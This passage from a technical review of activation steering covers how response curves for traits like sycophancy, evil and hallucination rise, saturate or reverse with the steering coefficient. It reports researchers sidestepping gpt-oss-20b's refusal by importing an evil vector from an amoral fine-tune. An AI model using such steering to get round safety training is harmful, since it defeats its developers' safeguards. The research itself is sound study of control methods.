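| 5 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.996 |

The probability of "Sure" peaks at about 0.32 near α = 2.25 and then falls, even though its logit keeps rising. A token gains probability only while its logit rises faster than the average rate across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average increases as "Absolutely" becomes more likely. Near α = 2.25, the average reaches 1, the rate at which the logit for "Sure" rises. "It" loses nearly all of its probability even though steering never changes its logit.

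The combined probability of the two agreeable words keeps rising, even though the probability of "Sure" eventually falls. A trait score can reverse because it weights the two words differently. Suppose a judge model gives replies that open with "It" a score of 20, those that open with "Sure" 80, and those that open with "Absolutely" 40, because they come across as insincere. As α goes from 0 to 5 in steps of 1, the mean trait score is 26, 33, 44, 48, 45 and 42, so it rises and then falls even though the logits are linear in α.

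In general, the slope of the mean score at any α equals the covariance between the tokens' scores and their logit slopes, under the steered probabilities. The mean rises as long as the continuations that steering favours most are also, on balance, the ones that score higher. (Researchers have measured inverted-U curves for several character traits, though there are other possible causes.)

### A theory of steering strength

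Taimeskhanov and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to a whole vocabulary and to the difference-of-means vectors that developers use. To get exact results, they make some strong assumptions:

- Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts.
- All the tokens in a context belong to one concept.
- A token z has probability a_z after a context from its own concept and a lower probability b_z after any other context.
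- The model consists of one adjustable vector for each context and a matrix that turns the vector into logits, with no layers between the steering and the output.
- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

Under these assumptions, steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

P_α(z | c) = p(z | c) e^(αM(z)) / ∑ p(z′ | c) e^(αM(z′)).

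Here c is the context, the sum runs over all tokens z′, and M(z) is the average of ln p(z | c) over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones. M(z) is the token's logit slope, like the 0, 1 and 2 in the example above. For a token of the target concept, M(z) = ln(a_z/b_z), so a word that is ten times as likely in joyful contexts as elsewhere has a slope of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 for a joy vector. Tokens outside the target concept have slopes of zero or less.

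Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this formula to prove that the probability of almost every token, like that of "Sure", rises to a single peak and then falls as α increases. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability always rises, and those with the lowest, whose probability always falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it, so the probability of on-topic tokens can still be rising over a range of α where that of the others is already falling. The position of each peak also depends on the context, which is one reason to expect the best α to vary between prompts.

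The total probability of the target concept, F, always rises with α. Its log-odds are

ln(F/(1 − F)) = r + ν(α),

where r is the starting value and ν(α) grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. If this gap stayed constant, F would follow an exact sigmoid. It usually changes, which stretches the curve in some places and compresses it in others. In the three-word example, the log-odds of the two agreeable words rise by 1.16 over the first unit of α and by 1.78 over the fourth. Even the log-odds aren't quite straight, because the mix of words changes.

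So this idealised model has monotone control over the probability of a concept, but not linear control. The other concepts mostly lose out. If a concept contains neither the tokens with the highest M nor those with the lowest, its probability goes to zero at both extremes. (The paper's discussion describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but the limit in the theorem is zero.)

This seems to contradict Park and colleagues, whose theorem has other concepts staying constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the disagreement as slight and suspect that it comes from different assumptions and definitions. The definitions matter a lot because Park and colleagues look at the probability of "King" when the only alternative is "king", while Taimeskhanov and colleagues look at probabilities across the whole vocabulary, where a gain for one concept must lower the probability of others. If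 steering reduces the probabilities of "King" and "king" by the same factor, their ratio stays constant even if both words become very unlikely. The assumptions also differ, since Park and colleagues steer with the true direction of the concept, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a difference of means.

The second version is more relevant to a developer, because a user who turns up agreeableness sees the whole reply and doesn't care about the relative probability of two words that the model no longer uses.

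The theory also covers the damage that steering does. *Cross-entropy* is the average of −ln p over the tokens of real text, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token, so a better predictor has a lower cross-entropy. For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that steering increases it by

½ Var(M) α²,

where Var(M) is the variance of the logit slopes under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, and the bottom of a valley is flat.

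A small α changes the trait with relatively little damage, because the effect on the trait is roughly proportional to α while the damage is roughly proportional to α². In the three-word example, doubling α from 0.25 to 0.5 slightly more than doubles the gain in agreeable words, from 0.028 to 0.063, but more than quadruples the extra cross-entropy, from 0.004 to 0.018.

A separate result describes the effect of very large coefficients in real transformers with all their layers. Each block normalises its input, so what the later layers add to the residual stream stays bounded however large α is. Once αv is much bigger than everything else in the stream, the logits approach those that the model would compute from v alone, regardless of the prompt. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues set α to 200 with a sycophancy vector, the ten most likely next tokens included "brilliant", "superior" and "impeccable".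 A user would get words like these whatever they asked, and raising α further would change almost nothing.

### Tests on real models

von Rütte and colleagues had noticed these shapes two years before there was a theory for them. They steered with 31 strengths on 64 prompts, and described the probability that a concept was present with a tanh curve, which is a rescaled sigmoid. The logarithm of *perplexity*, which is the same thing as cross-entropy, grew roughly as α². They used these shapes as working assumptions for a score that weighs the effect of steering against the loss of fluency, so their fits weren't an independent test of the shapes.

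Their results also show that the reachable range can be narrow. With the best settings they found and a limit on perplexity, the probability of humor in Llama 2 7B Chat ranged from 0.26 to 0.84, and that of creativity only from 0.24 to 0.53.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their theory on eleven models, from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. They steered twelve concepts, including traits such as sycophancy, impoliteness and apathy, and topics such as mathematics and medicine. For each coefficient, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present.

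The results matched the predictions about tokens and cross-entropy well. As α increased, the probability of most tracked concept-related words rose and then fell, though for a few it kept rising. Cross-entropy was U-shaped around α = 0 in all the models, but it levelled off at large coefficients, so von Rütte and colleagues' α² rule only works near zero.

The sigmoid for concept probability held less well. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe it as "more often true than false" across their additional experiments. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying and less consistent for Llama 2, and steering at early layers gave erratic results. In some cases, the most likely token over a range of coefficients was a punctuation mark such as a dash or a full stop, and the text drifted away from concept-related words and degenerated.

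One of the deviations came from the judge. Steering Gemma 3 1B towards evil made the measured probability rise, dip and then rise again. The early rise came from texts with words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A more precise prompt for the judge removed most of this rise. A dip in a response curve can therefore be a measurement error, and a developer should read the texts on both sides of a reversal before attributing it to the vector.

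The scoring method is a bigger limitation. The judge gave a text a 1 if it contained any word linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. If each token in a 100-token reply independently has a chance p of being such a word, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 10% for p = 0.001, 63% for p = 0.01 and 99% for p = 0.05. The average score is therefore close to its maximum when only one token in twenty is related to the concept. The score also can't distinguish a slightly cheerful reply from an ecstatic one. The sigmoids are good evidence that the presence of a concept saturates, but they don't show how a 0 to 100 score that measures degree and requires intelligible text would behave.

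### Length and angle

The softmax explains why probabilities flatten out, but not why log-odds do too, since a steady rise in the logits gives a steady rise in log-odds. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the log-odds of an answer that shows a concept against a matched answer that shows its opposite, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The log-odds rose in a roughly straight line for small coefficients, then levelled off. The paper found the same shape for scaled low-rank adapters and other weight changes, so an adapter's scale s isn't a linear control either.

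One proposed explanation is that activations normally stay close to a region that the model encountered in training. Adding a large multiple of the steering vector moves them outside that region, where the later layers can't process them properly. In support of this, the model's measured ability to do the task was highest near a coefficient of zero and declined in both directions.

Normalisation offers a more mechanical explanation. Before each attention or feed-forward block in a typical transformer, the model rescales its copy of the residual vector to a standard length. The block then depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length, so what counts is how far steering has turned the vector. Suppose the original vector h is perpendicular to v and equally long. The sum h + αv then makes an angle of arctan α with h, and the cosine of its angle with v is α/√(1 + α²):

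| α | Angle turned | Cosine with v | Length relative to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 76° | 0.97 | 4.12 |
| 8 | 83° | 0.99 | 8.06 |

Raising α from 0 to 1 turns the vector by 45°, from 1 to 2 by another 18°, and from 4 to 8 by only 7°. No coefficient can turn it by more than 90°. If a trait's logits were proportional to the cosine, they would rise almost linearly at first and then level off, much like the curves that Xu and colleagues measured.

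The angle also depends on the length of h. When v is perpendicular to h, the tangent of the angle is α|v|/|h|, so a coefficient of 1 turns an h twice as long as v by only 27°. The length of h varies between tokens, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that it varied much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models. The same coefficient therefore produces a range of angles within a single reply.

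The force a coefficient applies also depends on the layer. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same set of coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model as at layer 22, because the activation norms at layer 24 were about 2.5 times as large. Steering at layer 24 made the text incoherent.

To test whether the direction of activations carries the information, Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only the direction did about as well as probes given the full activations, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

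The length of the activations still affected the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the activations to a fixed cosine with the steering vector, then varied only their length. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activations 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that the extra length preserves other information in the activations that would otherwise be lost in a strong push towards one concept.

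Ordinary steering uses one coefficient to change both the angle and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva recommend setting them separately. Setting the cosine directly gives every token's activation the same final angle to v, whatever its starting angle, which should make the control more even. But equal steps in the cosine may not produce equal steps in a trait score. Their experiments also included no personality traits and steered each model at only one layer.

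### Where the response is nearly straight

For a small enough α, almost any smooth response looks like a straight line:

s(α) ≈ s(0) + s′(0)α.

This is true whether or not the model represents the trait linearly. The linear hypothesis adds a reason to expect that the slope s′(0) is positive, that it is similar across prompts when measured in log-odds, and that the straight part of the response curve is long enough to be useful.

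*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives how a concept's probability changes with steering strength. If a linear probe along a direction d gives the log-odds of the concept, then adding m times d to the activations adds a·m to the log-odds for every input, where a is the squared length of d. The probability is therefore a sigmoid function of m.

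They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain things, for personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. The average probability of an answer that matched the persona changed almost linearly with the steering coefficient between −1 and 1, and more slowly beyond that. The sigmoid described the results for coefficients up to 3 in either direction for some personas, but only up to 1.5 for others. It also fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

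How small α must be for the response to stay close to linear depends on the trait's starting probability. In the softmax example with a starting probability of 0.05, the straight-line estimate of the change is 10% too low once steering has added about 0.22 to the logit. With a starting probability of 0.5, the error reaches 10% only when steering has added about 1.1, because a sigmoid is straightest in the middle. It is therefore harder to raise a trait by a predictable amount when the model rarely shows it than when the model shows it about half the time.

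How linear the response is also depends on the steering vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures the response's curvature, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the steering vector moves in each direction. In some directions the curvature is so high that tiny changes to the vector cause large changes in the response, which differ from one input to the next. If a steering vector has a sizeable component along one of these directions, the linear range may be too short to use.

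A developer whose model scores 55 for agreeableness can reasonably try to reach 60 by measuring the slope near zero steering strength and extrapolating. If the model scores 10, the same method will probably miss the target, because the steep part of the curve lies between 10 and 60.

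## Response curves measured for steered character traits

Theory predicts that a small steering coefficient strengthens a trait roughly in proportion to its size, and that a large one mostly damages the text. To find where this change happens for traits such as sycophancy, researchers *sweep* the coefficient, generating replies at a series of values and scoring each batch. Many recent sweeps reuse the method and scoring of *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which automated turning a plain-English description of a trait into a steering vector.

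### Sweeps with persona vectors

For each trait, the model answers 20 questions under two sets of instructions, five that tell it to show the trait and five that tell it not to. The steering vector is the usual difference in mean activations between the two sets of replies. In the sweep, the model answers 20 other questions with no instruction, so any rise in the trait comes from the vector. GPT-4.1-mini judges the replies for both the trait and coherence.

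Jin and colleagues ran such a sweep on three models. They added the vector at layer 20 with coefficients from 0 to 6 in steps of 0.5, and sampled ten replies to each question. These are the highest mean trait scores they got while mean coherence stayed at 75 or above:

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Sycophancy | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
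| Hallucination | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |

Steering vectors can produce a sycophancy score of 60 in all of these models, but cannot produce an evil score of 40 in any of them. This limit is at least partly due to the vectors, since a trained controller in the same study reached an evil score of 43 or more on every model. Hallucination scores can reach 98.7 while the text stays coherent, because made-up claims can still be fluent and easy to understand.

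Choosing the best coefficient on the same questions used for scoring can inflate a method's score. When Jin and colleagues instead chose it on half of the questions and scored on the other half, the averages over the three traits barely changed (from 64.0 to 63.3 for Qwen, for example).

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) covers many more traits, sweeping 53 of them in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b with coefficients from 0 to 2.5 and using gpt-oss-20b as the judge. It calls a trait *natural* if its unsteered score is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, *steerable* if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10, and *intractable* if it starts below 70 and gains less than 10. In Qwen3 8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, only 18 were steerable. Exaggerated or unpleasant styles, such as hyperbole, impoliteness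 and sycophancy, gained the most.

These labels are based on gain, which is the score at a coefficient of 2.5 minus the score at 0, averaged over several layers. A trait that rose steeply up to a coefficient of 1 and then fell back would therefore count as intractable, so the labels are more informative about which traits respond to steering than about the shape of the curve.

gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil examples, so Zeng and colleagues had nothing to average. They took an evil vector from a version of the model that somebody else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. The evil score reached 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4. Scores between 0 and 100 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 48.6, and they only reach it if every reply scores 0 or 100. Most replies must therefore have been either very evil or hardly evil at all. A mean of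 61.6 here describes how often the vector worked more than how evil the typical reply was.

### Curves that rise and fall

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a much wider range of coefficients, from 1 to 20. They used the same method to make vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including the Big Five traits, sycophancy, deception, talking like a pirate and impersonating Marie Curie, and added them at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

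The mean trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. For most behaviours, the slope between coefficients of 1 and 20 was negative. These vectors would therefore fail the slope test even for directional control, though they might easily pass if the sweep stopped at the peak. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering.

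Bas and Novak's results for personality traits are hard to reconcile with each other. In the sweep, personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier than personas such as the pirate. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits had the highest mean of the categories they discuss, 90.8, compared with 67.1 for personas. I would not put much weight on either ranking, but the inverted U doesn't depend on them.

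Trait scores decline under strong steering because the text becomes too incoherent for a judge to find much of the trait in it. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a neuroticism vector with a coefficient of 2 made the model repeat itself endlessly. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) includes a reply at a coefficient of 2.5 that consists almost entirely of "just", "it", "right" and "all". Its coherence score was 90 points lower than without steering, and its trait score was almost 10 points lower.

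Some curves have other shapes. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits that matter when a model acts as an agent. Autonomy and deference rose steadily with steering strength, then dropped sharply. Steering eagerness to use tools made behaviour worse at intermediate strengths and produced a different, stable behaviour at high ones. Steering persistence and risk calibration only made the model ask the user fewer questions.

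The rise and fall also appears in measurements made without a judge model. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as they summarized news stories, chats and scientific papers, with coefficients from −5 to 5. They measured the results with word lists and small classifiers. In Llama 8B, sentiment rose across the whole range. Focus on a chosen topic rose up to a coefficient of 2 but was lower at 5, where the text had degraded.

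Even sentiment doesn't rise linearly with the coefficient. In Llama 1B, mean sentiment at coefficients of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 was −0.55, −0.30, −0.08, 0.20 and 0.79. Each of the first three steps raised it by 0.22 to 0.28, but the last raised it by 0.59. A developer who extrapolated from the first four points would expect about 0.45 at a coefficient of 2.

### Big Five directions in a larger model

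In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) built their vectors from graded scores instead of two opposite groups. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, producing five trait scores and a description for each. They then gave the model each description and recorded its activations as it answered ordinary questions. For each trait, they used linear regression to find the direction in these activations that best predicted the scores.

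The directions worked well as detectors, cleanly separating adjectives for high levels of a trait from adjectives for low levels, although the regression had never used those adjectives. To test steering, Frising and Balcells asked the model to choose the five statements that fitted it best from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. With the most reliable vector, the share of extraverted choices never moved in the wrong direction as the coefficient rose. It changed in jumps at unequal intervals, partly because choosing five statements allows only six possible shares. The model produced gibberish when the coefficient was above 0.4 or below -0.4.

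They saw little effect of steering in open-ended answers, and no observable effect on the choices when the prompt described an extravert. They judged the open-ended answers by reading them, so they could have missed a small shift. They also added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, which may have weakened its influence on a long answer. Most of the other studies add it at every token. Still, a clean direction for a trait did not guarantee control over it, as von Rütte and colleagues had also found for other concepts.

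### Ceilings and floors

Chat models start closer to one end of some trait scales. *Memory Inception* (2026) reports that on a Big Five questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.7 for agreeableness and 2.0 for neuroticism, while Qwen3 30B scored 4.2 and 2.5. The Llama model's agreeableness score can therefore rise by only 0.3 points but fall by 3.7, while its neuroticism score can rise by 3 points but fall by only 1.

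Those are self-reports, which are a poor guide to behaviour. But *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025), which used a questionnaire, answers to described situations and a classifier trained on human essays, also notes that high starting agreeableness can limit upward steering. A weak response to an agreeableness vector may therefore mean that the model is already about as agreeable as the test can measure. Steering the same model downwards is a better test of the vector.

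Zeng and colleagues' natural traits show the same limit on a larger scale. All nine traits they associate with agents, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, were natural in both models, and steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3 8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. They tested no negative coefficients, so their results don't show how far steering could lower these traits.

The summaries that Braun and colleagues studied contained almost no toxicity to begin with, so negative coefficients changed nothing. Positive coefficients had almost no effect up to about 2, and above that the model tended to repeat toxic words instead of writing a toxic summary. Braun and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training. When they combined the vector with a prompt that encouraged toxicity, moderate coefficients were enough to make the summaries toxic without completely degrading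 the text.

Steering a trait therefore requires room on the scale, but room is not enough. Unsteered scores for toxicity and evil are near the bottom of the scale, but the vectors barely raised them while the text was still intelligible. Developers should measure the slopes above and below the unsteered level separately, because it may be almost impossible to make a model kinder even when it is easy to make it blunter.

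### Amplifying an instruction

Agreeableness also resisted a quite different control. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built sliders for qualities such as "formal" or "funny" that leave the activations alone and change the next-token probabilities directly. At each step, the model computes the probabilities twice, once with an instruction such as "be funny" and once without it. For each token x, the software takes the difference

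F(x) = log p(x | with the instruction) − log p(x | without it),

and adds λF(x) to the log probability without the instruction. A λ of 0 ignores the instruction, 1 gives ordinary prompting, and larger values exaggerate it. If the instruction doubles a token's probability, a λ of 3 multiplies it by 8 before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This is the same kind of reweighting as in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory of steering vectors, except that the model works out the weights afresh for every token.

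Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3 8B on 35 qualities. They mapped levels 1 to 7 onto equally spaced values of λ from −10 to 10, and compared the method with prompts that stated the level, such as "formality: 2/7". A judge model rated the replies on the same scale, so perfect control would give a slope of 1 between requested and rated levels. The slope was 0.58 for their method and 0.31 for the numeric prompts, and their method was steeper on 30 of the 35 qualities. For "tense", the slope was 0.99 with their method and 0.10 with the numeric prompts.

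The five exceptions were agreeable, friendly, generous, warmth and active. The slope for "agreeable" was 0.32 with numeric prompts and 0.04 with the new method, and the slope for "generous" fell to −0.08 with the new method. If these traits start near the top of the scale, that could explain why they don't rise at high settings, but not why they don't fall at low ones. The numeric prompts changed the agreeableness scores somewhat, so the judge could evidently detect differences in that trait. Perhaps the text was of poor quality at a λ of −10.

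The seven settings (λ values of −10, −6.7, −3.3, 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10) were also too far apart to show much about the shape of the curve. Zhang and colleagues found that the effect grew up to about 3.3 and then levelled off, so two of the three settings above neutral were on the flat part. They limited the finished slider to values from 0 to 3. That range lies between two neighbouring test settings, so the slope of 0.58 doesn't show whether each notch of the slider has the same effect.

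### What strong steering costs

As the coefficient increases, the text often becomes inaccurate before it becomes unreadable. In the summaries Braun and colleagues generated, a vector for positive sentiment first led the model to add happy events that weren't in the article, and a negative one led it to add grim details. The model began repeating itself only at higher coefficients. Larger models were less prone to both problems. A coherence judge would catch the repetition but could easily miss the invented details.

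Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured the tradeoff between strength and text quality when steering emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o labelled the emotion in each open-ended reply and rated the reply's coherence from 1 to 5. Without steering, coherence was 4.7.

| Method | Replies with the intended emotion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Vector in two middle layers, coefficient 3 | 50% | 4.6 |
| Vector in two middle layers, coefficient 5 | 75% | 3.9 |
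| Vector in all layers, coefficient 0.55 | 73% | 4.0 |
| Vector in all layers, coefficient 0.8 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Prompt with examples | 87% | 4.3 |

Only one vector beat the prompt in this table, and the text it produced was barely coherent. But vectors gave finer control, since the intensity of the emotion rose steadily with the coefficient, whereas prompts asking for slight or intense emotion all produced about the same amount.

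Steering can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Auto Steer uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. The tool adjusts the features that distinguish examples of the desired behaviour from other text, rather than adding a difference of means. Sprejer and colleagues asked two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, while steering them towards 14 styles such as humorous, concise or empathetic.

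With a plain instruction to adopt the style, Llama 8B answered 66% of the questions correctly, slightly more than with no instruction. With Auto Steer, it answered 46% correctly, and Llama 70B's accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5 for Llama 8B and from 4.9 to 3.9 for Llama 70B. Auto Steer raised the score for the requested style by less than half a point on a 5-point scale.

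The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the style. Llama 8B still got 61% right when steered to be concise, but only 32% when steered to be humorous and 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, when steered to be educational. Some of the loss came from replies without a valid answer, which Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong. They also tested only the strength that Auto Steer chose, so their results don't show how much accuracy weaker steering would have preserved.

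Accuracy was 30–35% among the least coherent replies and 70–90% among the most coherent. Requiring a minimum level of coherence should therefore screen out many of the failures, but not all, since the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Bas and Novak found that traits rise and then fall, while *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* reports curves that only rise. Much of the difference could come from how researchers treat broken text. Suppose a model gives 100 replies at each of three coefficients, and the judge gives every unintelligible reply a trait score of 5:

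| Coefficient | Intelligible replies | Their mean trait score | Mean over all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 75 | 68 |
| 3 | 40 | 90 | 39 |

The same model, vector and replies can produce three different curves, depending on which replies are averaged. Averaging all of them gives an inverted U of 50, 68 and 39. Dropping the unintelligible replies gives 50, 75 and 90, which is nearly a straight line. Dropping any coefficient with low average coherence leaves 50 and 68, a monotone curve with a shorter range.

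Published sweeps differ in how they handle degraded output. Bas and Novak averaged all the replies that the judge was able to score. The study of personality sliders excluded any setting that made perplexity more than 50% worse, so its monotone curves describe only the remaining settings. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steered sycophancy, also excluded degraded settings. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead adjusts each method's coefficient until coherence is 80 and compares trait scores there. This allows a fair comparison between methods but gives only one point on each curve.

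Requiring a minimum level of coherence can even change whether a trait counts as steerable in the same model. Zeng and colleagues labeled evil as a trait that steering can raise in Qwen3 8B, while Jin and colleagues got no more than 3.3 out of 100 from an evil vector in that model. Only Jin and colleagues' figure has a coherence requirement, but the layers and judges also differed, so coherence may not be the whole explanation.

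The curve's shape also depends on the range of steering strengths tested. A sweep from 0 to 2.5 may end before the peak, and a sweep from 1 to 20 may show mostly decline. The choice of judge probably affects the overall shape less. Zeng and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini score the same steered replies from a third model for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and the two judges produced similar curves. What the judge measures matters more. For example, a count of replies that show an emotion levels off once every reply shows it, even if the emotion could still grow stronger.

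Allowing for these differences, most of the sweeps have a middle range in which a higher coefficient gives more of the trait and the text remains usable. Above that range, the trait levels off or declines as the text degrades. The initial rise and levelling off resemble the theoretical sigmoid, but the sigmoid doesn't include the decline, which comes from the damage to the text. For toxicity in summaries and evil in Llama 3.1 8B, the middle range was so narrow or so flat that the coefficient gave hardly any control.

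### Coefficients in different models

The middle range lies in very different places in different studies:

| Study | Model | Layers | Approximate useful coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frising and Balcells | Llama 3.3 70B | All | Up to 0.4 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | A few in the middle | 1 to 8 |
| Braun and colleagues | 13 models | Middle to late | Up to 2 |
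| *Playing Devil's Advocate* | Qwen | Not comparable | Around 200 |
| *Playing Devil's Advocate* | Gemma | Not comparable | Around 2,000 |

These coefficients differ by a factor of thousands mainly because they multiply vectors of different lengths. Banayeeanzade and colleagues scale every vector to length one, while Braun and colleagues leave the difference of means at its original length. The number of steered layers also matters. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a coefficient of 0.55 in every layer adds up to 17.6 units of length if the vectors point in roughly the same direction. A coefficient of 5 in two layers adds up to only 10 units, even though the coefficient is larger.

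Even with the same method, a steering strength that works in one model can be far too high for another. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, vectors for sceptical roles reduced sycophancy most clearly at a strength of 2,000 in Gemma, but in Qwen the text had already degraded at 500 in some settings.

Dividing by the typical length of the residual stream would remove some of these differences, but probably not all. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* concludes that the length of a vector doesn't predict which curve a trait will follow, and that some directions do more damage than others. Its main example is weak evidence, since the vector that caused a collapse at a coefficient of 3 was nearly three times as long as the one that didn't. In a broader test of 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how well steering worked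 and the separation between a vector's positive and negative examples. For a vegan persona, they also found that vectors made from more examples peaked at higher coefficients, so the right setting can change when a developer adds data.

Measuring a full sweep of five layers and six coefficients took Zeng and colleagues roughly 10 hours per trait for Qwen3 8B on one graphics processor. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search that takes less compute. It tries whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers, then moves in steps of 0.1 around the best one, and requires a mean coherence of at least 75. The first pass tests each setting on only five questions. If reply scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the mean of five has a standard error of about 13 points, which is precise enough to find the middle range but not to distinguish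 a setting that gives 60 from one that gives 50.

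## Why one steering strength affects prompts differently

The average score over many prompts can rise smoothly even when steering affects individual prompts very differently. Suppose a developer's model averages 49 for agreeableness over 100 prompts, and a steering vector raises the score by 20 points on 70 of them and lowers it by 10 on the other 30. The mean rises by 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 points, to the 60 the developer wanted. But on 30 of the prompts, the user gets a less agreeable reply than the model would have given without steering.

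To find such reversals, researchers need a measure that works for a single prompt. The trait score of one reply won't do, because a drop from 50 to 40 could be chance variation between samples. The usual solution is a question with two possible answers, one that shows the trait (y₊) and one that shows its opposite (y₋). The *logit difference*,

m(α) = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋),

comes straight from the model's output layer, involves no sampling and equals the log-odds of the trait-showing answer against the other one. *Per-prompt steerability* is the slope of the straight line that best fits m at several values of the steering coefficient α. If the slope is negative, steering towards the trait makes the trait-showing answer less likely on that prompt. Studies often fit the line to the average over all prompts instead, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026)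 does, and that slope can't reveal reversals.

### Four invented prompts

A prompt can disappoint because the vector points in the wrong direction for it, because the direction is right but the strength is wrong, or because the prompt leaves no room for more of the trait. Here are the probabilities of the trait-showing answer for four invented prompts, starting from logit differences of −1, −6, 6 and −1:

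| Prompt | Slope | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds well | 2 | 27% | 73% | 99% |
| Needs more strength | 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 50% |
| Has no room | 2 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | −1 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Mean | | 38% | 47% | 63% |

The mean rises steadily, although only one prompt behaves as the developer would expect. At α = 1, the other three probabilities have hardly risen or have fallen, and the developer would need to handle each case differently. A larger coefficient helps the second prompt, has no effect on the third and makes the fourth worse. The slopes separate these cases better than the probabilities at α = 1 do, because the second and third prompts respond to steering exactly as strongly as the first.

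A prompt's subject can also limit how much steering changes a trait in free-text replies. A reply to "What is the capital of France?" has little room for sycophancy at any coefficient, so we can't judge the vector from a flat trait score on that question.

### How often steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine this variation prompt by prompt, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They made difference-of-means vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat from 40 datasets of two-choice questions, which covered traits and opinions such as openness, narcissism, sycophancy and short-sightedness. They made each vector from 40% of the questions in a dataset and tested it on 50%, using seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5.

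Every dataset contained prompts with negative slopes, and in several, nearly half the slopes were negative. The slopes tended to cluster around a single value in datasets where steering worked well on average, but often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, where it worked badly.

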